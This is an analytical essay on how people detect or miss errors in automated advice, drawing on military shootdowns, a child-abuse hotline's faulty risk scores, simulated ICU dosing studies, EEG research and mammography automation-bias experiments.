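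Confusion between two aircraft may also have contributed. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical office, describes Rogers asking about the airliner by its original track number, 4474. Someone answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. That was true, but the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its aircraft carrier.

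The inquiry's timeline partly supports this. One operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that crew members later reported for the airliner. But the system dropped that track about 40 seconds later, and the coordinator kept reporting a descent until the missiles left the ship. The mix-up could have started the error, and expectation could explain why it continued even though many consoles showed the correct altitude.

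The crew had some reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But crews presumably challenged the aircraft that already worried them, so these figures are a poor guide to what was taking off from Bandar Abbas. Ten civilian flights were due to leave the airport that day. A crew member checked the timetable but failed to find Flight 655. Cox attributes this partly to the dim lighting, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

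Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and nothing had proved that this one was harmless. Crowe is right that a climb would not have identified it as an airliner. Aegis showed the correct altitude but could not identify the type of aircraft, which was the captain's main question. But the timing favours Crist's view, because Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, before the coordinator first reported a descent, and gave the order to fire soon after that report. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

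### More trust or less?

In 1988 the Vincennes crew misread correct information from their computer, while the Patriot crews in 2003 believed a computer that was wrong. Instructions to trust the computer more might have saved Flight 655, but not the Tornado, because the Patriot crews already trusted theirs. Instructions to trust it less might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved Flight 655.

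Both crews felt strongly that they were under attack. People have little reason to look for other evidence when the machine supports such a belief, and they may not notice when it contradicts the belief. Feeling certain doesn't help them tell which of these errors they are making. Petrov also judged his alarm by what he expected to see, but his expectation happened to count against an attack.

### Design, orders and missing information

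Much of this can be explained by the circumstances, without appealing to the crews' psychology. When the British government published the Tornado findings, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. The computer's criteria were too broad, the aircraft's IFF had failed, the battery lacked communications, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The circumstantial explanation is very strong for the Tornado, because the crew saw what they would have seen if a real missile had been coming. Even an excellent judge could have done little except wait, and the crew had been trained not to. If Hawley's account is correct, the F/A-18 case supports the same explanation, because an order to get ready should not have launched a missile.

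Design, orders and gaps in training also mattered on the Vincennes. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. Crowe recommended adding a sign to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had revised its rules of engagement to emphasise that captains did not have to wait until somebody shot at them, which lowered the threshold for firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that congressional auditors had complained that operational tests of Aegis lacked the stress training that might have prepared operators for combat.

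However, people with much the same information reached a different conclusion. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away, and its crew had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and showed no sign of a fighter's radar, and decided that it was an airliner. His judgement was somewhat easier to make, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Still, his conclusion and the suggestion by an officer on the Vincennes that it was a commercial flight show that it was possible to identify the aircraft correctly.

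Carlson had found the error but did not tell the Vincennes. According to Cox, he assumed that its more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own.

Rogers's earlier decisions also helped to create the pressure he was under. Cox writes that Rogers pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after his helicopter reported that they had fired on it. Other officers had already worried about his approach. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Carlson's predecessor on the Sides recalls thinking that the Vincennes had come too close to an Iranian frigate in an earlier encounter. A captain who avoids such a fight has more time to study an unknown aircraft, so some of the most important judgements come well before the last minute.

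American investigators considered the same two explanations after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, mistaking it for a cruise missile. Both aviators ejected safely. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that a second missile missed another F/A-18 by about 100 feet. The Gettysburg's data link and identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* (TWZ) reports that the investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew.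 Nobody had told the sailors on watch that the IFF was not working, so they had less reason to doubt what they saw.

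## Child-abuse hotline staff shown wrong risk scores

Like the sailors on the Gettysburg, staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not know their equipment was faulty. In August 2016 the county began giving them a computer-generated risk score for most calls, and for a year or more many of the scores were wrong. Because the hotline handled thousands of calls, some with wrong scores and some with right ones, researchers could compare how staff treated the two, which is impossible with a single missile alarm. The staff also had far more time than an air-defence crew. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report.

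### The tool and its flag

The hotline's screeners decide whether to "screen in" a call, which starts an investigation of the family, or "screen it out". They can search county records on everyone involved, including earlier welfare investigations, criminal cases and use of public mental health services. Because these records contain hundreds of items, too many to weigh properly for every call, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into one number.

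The tool's first version contained two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a child would go into foster care within two years, and the other the chance that somebody would call about the child again. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, with 20 being the highest risk. The screen showed only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the call. If a call was about one child, who scored 15 for another call and 17 for foster care, the screen would show 17.

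If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, staff could still screen out the call if a supervisor approved. Supervisors approved this for 21% of flagged children (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. In the process they describe, screeners gathered information, judged the risk and made a recommendation before running the tool, so most had already formed an opinion when they saw the score. A supervisor then read the report together with the score and made the final decision.

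### Zeros in place of records

Some of the tool's database queries about a family returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with several earlier investigations might count as having none. This usually lowered the score, but it could presumably also raise it, because some information in the records lowers a family's score. Cheng and colleagues quote county figures showing that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits.

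Sources disagree about how long the fault lasted. In a 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services places it in the tool's first year, and Cheng and colleagues say it ended in December 2017. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), a study led by a different Cheng, reports that it continued until February 2019. If so, it outlasted the tool's first version, which the county replaced in December 2018, according to the department's *Developing predictive risk models support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2019).

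The first study of the fault was De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In 2022 the same researchers, with Fogliato as first author, published a fuller analysis under the same main title. It covers 10,946 calls from the tool's first 17 months and 12,680 from the preceding 19 months. The researchers left out calls on which staff had no choice, such as those alleging sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

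For each call after the tool's introduction, the researchers had the score that staff saw and a score calculated later from corrected inputs. The later score is "correct" only in that it used the right inputs, and it could still be a poor guide to whether a particular child was safe.

By this standard, 5,836 of the displayed scores were too low, 2,652 were too high and only 2,458 were correct. Although 78% were wrong, most of the errors were small, and only 10% of scores were off by more than five points. A score of 12 instead of 13 is hardly different advice. The flags are a better test because a flag was either shown or not.

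| Flag due? | Flag shown? | Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 891 | About 77% |
| Yes | No | 1,958 | About 77% |
| No | No | 8,056 | About 49% |
| No | Yes | 41 | Higher than 49%, but very uncertain |

The fault removed more than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared. Staff screened in calls that should have been flagged at about the same rate whether or not they saw the flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this held even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

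### Scores that were too low

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff treated calls with similar displayed scores differently when the correct scores differed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the others. Staff who simply followed the displayed score would have screened in both groups at similar rates.

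The investigations suggest these were good decisions. Among screened-in families in the same range of scores, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The county says investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them. But nobody investigated the families whom staff screened out, so those decisions can't be checked in the same way.

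Fogliato and colleagues then made a stricter comparison between calls with the same correct score. They used a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, and controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Staff were more likely to screen in a call if its displayed score was too low. The odds were about 70% higher (a coefficient of 0.53), so a call that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of being investigated had about a 63% chance. Once investigated, these families also had almost three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

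Staff screened in these calls more often than calls with the same correct score and no error. If they had only made up for the fault, the two rates would have been equal, which suggests that these calls were riskier than even the correct score indicated. The coefficient of 0.53 therefore mixes any skill at correcting errors with a difference between the families, and the data can't separate the two.

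The families probably did differ, because the fault was not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other information which scores would be wrong. A false zero also doesn't change the score of a family whose true value is zero, so the fault must have mainly affected families with something in their records.

### Scores and flags that were too high

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 calls, including many of the same ones, and allowed for the displayed score and many details of the case. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a call if its score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. The researchers suggest that overestimates may be harder to recognise, and that staff would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger, which would be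 a response bias.

Judges in Maryland showed roughly the opposite pattern. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. The errors people reject may therefore depend partly on which mistakes they would rather make.

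Staff were more likely to screen in the 41 wrongly flagged calls than similar calls without a flag, and investigators were less likely to find that the families needed services. These differences hint at automation bias, but neither met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had interpreted staff's response to wrong flags more favourably, because staff screened in 57% of wrongly flagged calls, compared with 66% of flagged calls overall. Both interpretations could be right, since wrong flags may push staff towards investigating, but less often than right flags do. The percentages imply that staff rejected 43% of wrong flags and about 34% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.2. With about 40 wrong flags, the true d′ could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6.

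Some staff who accepted a wrong flag may have disagreed with it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites interviews in which screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

### Correcting errors without noticing them

None of this shows that staff sensed anything wrong with the scores. Cheng and Chouldechova say the staff were unaware of the fault, although it affected more than three-quarters of the calls in the main analysis.

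Screeners could have corrected errors without noticing them. Suppose a screener thinks a call deserves a 17, but the screen shows 11 because of a false zero. If she weights the two equally, she arrives at 14, and if she screens in every call above 12, she will screen in this one. She has correctly overridden a wrong score without detecting the error, and she would have averaged the two numbers in the same way if the 11 had been right.

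A person can catch a machine's error this way only if her information is independent of the fault, as it was at the hotline. Staff heard the caller's account, while the tool relied on records. They could also open those records in their own software, which showed the true values. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent check, because their identification friend-or-foe (IFF) check only repeated the computer's.

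Screeners had information independent of the score, which explains their correct overrides more simply than a sense for machine error does. Some may well have been startled by a low score for a family they knew had a long history, but the researchers had no record of what anyone thought at the time, only of the decisions.

A comparison with the years before the tool could have helped to show whether staff noticed the errors. Staff saw no scores in 2015, so they couldn't have noticed wrong ones. If they had still screened in more of the calls that the faulty tool would have scored too low, the later pattern could have arisen without anyone noticing an error. But the researchers couldn't calculate the wrong scores the tool would have produced in 2015, because neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

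Fogliato and colleagues argue that the decisions can show that staff did not follow the scores indiscriminately, which is a weaker claim than saying staff could tell when a score was wrong.

### Better than before, even with a faulty tool

Staff took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they screened in 65% of the calls that would have deserved a flag and 61% of the others. Afterwards, they screened in 77% and 49%. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar change between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so a gradual trend probably doesn't explain the difference.

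Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.1 to about 0.8. Here d′ measures how well staff separated high-risk calls from the rest, not how well they separated wrong scores from right ones. It also uses the corrected model as the standard, so some of the rise may only reflect staff coming to agree with the model. The results of the investigations modestly support a real improvement, as the share of screened-in calls that led to services rose from 14% to 17% and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%.

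The improvement is surprising when most of the flags were missing. Fogliato and colleagues note that the displayed scores for these calls were usually still fairly high, so staff had some warning. They also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in the records, which was the information its database queries were missing.

### Why nobody noticed the pattern

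Staff had little chance of working out the fault from the scores alone, because the tool didn't show the inputs and nobody could see the false zeros. Fogliato and colleagues think staff might have discovered the problem if the tool had shown the inputs. But they also see a danger that staff might then have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

Screeners also disagreed with the tool for reasons unrelated to the fault. Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. One screener complained that it ignored the allegation, even if the caller had reported that "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". These interviews took place after the county had fixed the fault, so the complaints were about a tool that was working as intended. For a screener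 who regularly disagreed with the tool, one more odd score would have been weak evidence of a broken database.

Some disagreements arose because the tool predicted risk, while staff judged whether an investigation would help. In one call that the researchers observed, the family had a long record and the score was 20, but the screener wanted to screen out the call because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. The prediction and the screener's decision may both have been right, so such decisions are hard to classify as correct overrides or false objections.

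Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than staff did, but concluded that staff had a different aim, mainly the child's immediate safety. They also found that staff decisions narrowed the racial gap in screening rates. If the county had investigated every child with a correct score of 15 or more, it would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. Staff screened in 62% and 53%.

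### Did experience help?

Many of the staff had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might explain why they coped so well with wrong scores, and wondered whether staff hired later would do as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the tool was introduced. The 16 junior screeners had started after that and handled at least 300 calls. They classed the other 49 as temporary staff.

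Junior screeners followed the scores slightly more closely than senior ones. For each extra point on the displayed score, the chance of an investigation rose by about 1.1 percentage points with a junior screener and 0.8 with a senior one. Senior screeners were more likely to screen in a call at any given score. Supervisors said they sometimes gave senior screeners more complex cases, which may explain part of that difference.

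Yet experience made no detectable difference to correcting the errors. For calls without a flag, the screen-in rate was higher when the score was too low, by about 14 percentage points among senior screeners, 15 among junior screeners and 14 among temporary staff. Correcting the errors apparently did not require years of unaided practice. All three groups could hear the caller and open the correct records, so this result also favours independent information as the explanation.

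The comparison is imperfect because screeners did not work alone. Cheng and colleagues describe an office of tightly packed cubicles where people overheard each other's calls and asked for advice. Supervisors made the final decisions. New recruits may therefore have benefited from their colleagues' experience.

### What caseworkers say when a score surprises them

The Allegheny studies can't show what people say to each other when a score looks wrong. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained recordings of such conversations in Douglas County, Colorado, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Teams of caseworkers there met to decide which reports to investigate, and the county randomly assigned some teams to use a similar tool, which also gave scores from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed each report before looking at its score. The researchers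 transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said she didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who would be expected to enter foster care. This could have helped, but the teams did not discuss it.

Allegheny County shows signs of the same pattern. The tool's introduction changed decisions most for the highest-risk calls, and further checks by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that differences in score gained influence only near the top of the scale. An error in the middle of the scale may therefore do little harm because staff aren't using the score there, rather than because they detect the error.

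The Douglas County teams sometimes guessed the score before looking. In one case a caseworker guessed 8, but the score was 15. After a colleague confirmed that the family had little history, the caseworker decided to "stick with 8". Teams usually attributed such differences to the tool's limitations, saying that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it had no information about the current situation.

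Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did not use the current report. Others were guesses. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this tool did not use them.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered the ambiguous evidence after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues already dealing with the family. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

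These caseworkers did not follow the machine blindly, but the study doesn't show that they could tell its good scores from its bad ones. It had no known errors to test them with, and a team can use the same objections to dismiss either a correct score or a wrong one. The recordings also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them.

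One caseworker came close to describing an explicit check on the scores. She said that if a child in the family had died and the score was not high, there had to be a problem with the tool. But the researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its own view, so a wrong score that matched the team's opinion would probably have gone unchallenged.

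## Intensive-care doctors offered unsafe drug doses

The fault in Allegheny County was an accident, and nobody recorded what the screeners were thinking when they saw a wrong score. In a simulation, researchers can plant errors and watch what people do. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) offered 38 intensive-care doctors a mixture of safe and dangerous drug doses, asked whether they would stop each dose, and tracked the eye movements of half the doctors.

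### Six patients and a fictitious AI

The simulated patients all had sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Far too much or too little of either can kill a patient, but between those extremes nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

Each doctor entered a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a nurse played by one of the researchers. After examining the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation. The doctor chose doses again, then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The doctors were under no time pressure.

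The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and presented them as the output of an AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors would have some initial trust in the system.

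### What the doctors stopped

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity, but these rates give a d′ of about 1.5. With 76 unsafe recommendations and 152 safe ones, the true value could plausibly be between 1.1 and 1.9. The students in Skitka's flight trials scored about 1.2 and leaned heavily towards accepting the computer's advice, whereas the doctors leaned slightly towards rejecting it (c is about −0.2).

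A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about 59% of the doctors' objections were justified. If only one recommendation in a hundred had been unsafe, and the doctors had objected to the same percentage of unsafe recommendations and the same percentage of safe ones, about 3% of their objections would have been justified.

Some objections to safe doses may have been reasonable, because "safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme. The doctors also disagreed widely before they saw any advice, so a dose one of them would have chosen could look wrong to another.

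| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Either of these | Between 36% and 65% | 92% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but the two figures count different things. The 92% includes doctors who didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would probably have stopped it. The 29% excludes such requests. Including them would raise it to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many doctors both stopped the advice and asked for help. Counting requests in both groups gives a d′ between 1.0 and 1.8,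 which may be no better than 1.5.

A request for help also doesn't show that a doctor noticed an error. Doctors wanted a second opinion on 40% of patients before seeing any advice. Unsafe advice raised this to 57%, which suggests that the advice did worry some of them.

Experience made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe doses. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79%, and more experienced doctors stopped 83%. The junior doctors were much more likely to want a second opinion (70% against 28%), so a hospital that gave them a dosing tool without a senior colleague to consult would lose some of its protection against unsafe doses.

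To test how firmly the doctors held their views, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change their minds about one of the two unsafe recommendations. Only two of the 38 gave in. Both were juniors who had intended to stop the dose and now accepted it.

### Where they looked

The eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe.

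Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it. This finding is a poor test of whether explanations help, because the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case. The sample was also too small to detect a modest difference.

The doctors did not look significantly more at the monitor, the chart or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They seem to have recognised that the dose was implausible as soon as they read it, since investigating it would presumably have meant going back to the patient's blood pressure or blood results. This is the best evidence so far of people sensing that a machine is wrong, because neither the Allegheny records nor Petrov's interviews can show what anyone did in the moments after seeing the machine's output.

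Still, an eye tracker can't record a comparison made from memory. A doctor who had read the blood pressure two minutes earlier had no need to look at it again. The 19 doctors were also less experienced than the full group. Only six (32%) were seniors, compared with 55% of all participants.

### A dose already in mind

A simpler explanation for the doctors' success is that they compared the advice with a dose they had already chosen after examining the patient. If a doctor has just chosen 0.1 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute and the screen shows 0.6, she can notice the difference without feeling that 0.6 is dangerous. This would be an explicit check, although a very quick one that doesn't require a second look at the chart.

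The objections to safe advice fit this explanation. Doctors who judged only whether a dose was dangerous should have accepted nearly all the safe ones, even if they would have chosen differently. The researchers had explained this distinction before the experiment, and in a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. But a doctor who compared the advice with their own dose would often have found a large gap, because the doctors' first choices of fluid differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour.

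Festor and colleagues also checked whether doctors with unusual first doses were more likely to accept unsafe advice, as they might be if they compared the advice only with their own dose. The doctors who missed the most unsafe recommendations had first doses further from the average, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The doctors accepted only about 13 unsafe recommendations in total, so this check could have missed a real effect.

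Comparison is a more likely explanation than stubbornness. The doctors had already committed to doses, but after seeing the advice they changed at least one dose for 46% of the patients.

The simulation did not show any doctors the advice before they had chosen a dose, so researchers cannot use it to separate recognition from comparison. If comparison explains most of the result, doctors might do worse in a hospital where the recommended dose is already on the screen when they reach the bed. The screeners in Allegheny County also usually formed their own opinion before seeing the score.

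Doctors could still be influenced by a dose they rejected. Festor and colleagues measured influence as how far a doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the gap between the two. For example, a doctor who starts at 0.1, sees a recommendation of 0.5 and settles on 0.2 has moved a quarter of the way. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The same share means a larger change when the recommended dose is extreme, which may be why vasopressor doses changed more after unsafe advice. In the scenario that Festor and colleagues highlight, the doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have caught the problem.

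### Extreme errors and ordinary ones

The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and they acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in practice. They took their definition of unsafe from Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who listed four hazards for an AI that recommends sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. These included giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure, and giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They describe such decisions as "'obviously' dangerous".

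Real doctors sometimes make these decisions. In the American hospital records that the 2022 team examined, doctors gave the maximum vasopressor dose in only 2.5% of cases of high blood pressure, but they gave no vasopressors and little or no fluid in 54% of cases of very low pressure. The team suggests that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A rule based on a few measurements can therefore label a decision as obviously dangerous when the doctor has a reason for it.

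In signal detection theory, the same person has a higher d′ for more extreme errors because those errors seem more wrong. The d′ of 1.5 therefore measures how well these doctors detected absurd doses, and is weak evidence of how well they would detect moderately wrong ones.

Advice within the normal range can change what doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors sepsis cases on a computer, some with doses suggested by a real AI. Doctors who saw the suggestions prescribed fluid doses that differed by about 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patients without advice. Adding an explanation made no clear difference. Nobody could say whether these changes were improvements, because there was no agreed correct dose.

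Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked five experts to rate every possible treatment for six complex cases. Then 228 critical-care doctors in the United States chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment for each patient. The advice came from a real model that performed well overall but was often wrong in complicated cases. Its mistakes were plausible, and even unaided doctors chose a treatment with the experts' top rating only 47.1% of the time.

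Some of the doctors saw a single recommended treatment. They chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, who couldn't see the recommendation. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so this measure gives no evidence that the doctors could tell them apart.

Yet the doctors chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the model would have achieved this 31.8% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues found that when the advice was poor, doctors chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions, for example by accepting the recommended fluid but changing the vasopressor. Unaided doctors chose the same treatments in 25.5% of decisions. When the advice was good, doctors who saw it chose treatments one step away less often than unaided doctors did, in 21.3% of decisions compared with 48.7%.

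A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would list all these adjustments as rejections, even though the doctors had used some of the advice. Their success is weaker evidence of error detection than it looks. The increase after poor advice was not statistically significant by itself, although the difference between good and poor advice was. The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% could be chance. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. One said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Thinking again can improve a treatment plan even if the doctor doesn't realize the advice was bad.

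Festor's doctors had other reasons to be cautious. The researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, on new patients. The AI was made up, but the warning probably made the doctors readier to object than they would be after months of using a tool their hospital had approved. They also had to say, for every patient, whether they would stop the recommendation. On a real ward, nobody asks this each time, and other patients need the doctor's attention. Intensive-care doctors also don't normally choose exact hourly doses. They usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drugs to reach it.

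### Brain signals when a machine makes a mistake

Eye movements show what attracted a doctor's attention. Researchers have also looked for a more direct sign that someone has noticed an error. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

When people press the wrong button in a fast task, the voltage over the front and middle of the head dips about 80 milliseconds later. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) explain in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* that this dip, the error-related negativity, probably reflects an automatic comparison between the intended response and the actual one. The voltage then rises a few hundred milliseconds after the mistake, and this rise, the error positivity, is more closely linked to awareness of the error. Similar signals occur when people watch somebody else make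 a mistake.

They can also occur when people watch a machine, as de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) showed with 19 people in *Learning From the Slips of Others*. The participants saw an arrow pointing left or right, then one of two circles lit up to show which direction an algorithm had chosen. Some algorithms were right 90% of the time and others 60%. The algorithms' errors produced both the dip and the rise. The rise was larger for errors by the more reliable algorithms (6.3 microvolts, against 3.6) and when people said they trusted the algorithm more. Telling people that experts or novices had written the program did not affect the signals.

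Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, repeated much of this with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, using the letters S and H instead of arrows. This time the machine's errors produced no early dip. They did produce the rise linked to awareness, but it was about the same size for reliable and unreliable models. A later wave, between 500 and 700 milliseconds after the model's answer, was larger for errors by the model that was right 90% of the time. Stites and colleagues think this wave resembles the brain's usual response to a rare and surprising event.

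In both experiments, people's brains responded differently to a machine's right and wrong answers, but the signal that showed this best differed between the two. A stronger response went with more trust in the 2018 experiment, while a stronger late wave went with less trust in one of the four conditions of the 2026 experiment. An employer could not yet use either signal to measure whether an operator trusts a system too much.

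These tasks were also far easier than choosing a drug dose. The correct answer had just been on the screen, and when Stites and colleagues occasionally asked whether the model had been right, participants answered correctly 93% to 97% of the time. Their brains could register a mismatch because they already knew the answer. A doctor who is unsure of the right dose has nothing to compare the recommendation with, so a wrong dose may not produce that signal.

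Even a clear signal may not lead someone to override the machine. The participants in both experiments only watched, and neither team measured whether a stronger signal made people less likely to follow the machine later. Someone who notices a mismatch must still decide whether the machine or their own judgement is wrong, and then be willing and able to act. The two junior doctors had already decided to stop a dangerous dose when they gave in to the nurse. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence in their eye-tracking data that doctors who looked more at the advice were more or less influenced by it.

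Engineers have tried to bypass the human decision. In an experiment that de Visser and colleagues describe, people watched a robot reach for one of two targets while a computer analysed their EEG. When the computer detected an error signal, the robot could switch targets mid-reach. This works if the signal means the robot is wrong, but if it means only that the person is surprised, the robot would also abandon correct choices the person hadn't expected. Stites and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart, because every surprising answer in their experiment was an error.

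## Radiologists, nurses and teachers given plausible wrong answers

The intensive-care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses, but those doses were extreme. Plausible wrong answers are harder to reject. Researchers have planted them in mammograms, diagnoses, exam marks and company reports, and the share that people rejected ranged from about a fifth to more than four-fifths.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

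Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that the radiologists were told came from an AI. BI-RADS is a standard scale that ranges from normal to almost certainly cancer. Because many images are ambiguous, a wrong category can look reasonable. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

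| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Lowest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. It counts a wrong suggestion as rejected only if the radiologist gave the correct rating. Some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion but chosen another wrong category, so the true rejection rate and d′ could be higher. The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and correctly rated about 20% of the images with wrong ones, so these averages give no sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists clearly could, to some extent, but they still misrated more than half of the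 images with wrong suggestions.

Diagnostic Imaging reported that the experiment had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard ones that many radiologists would have misrated anyway.

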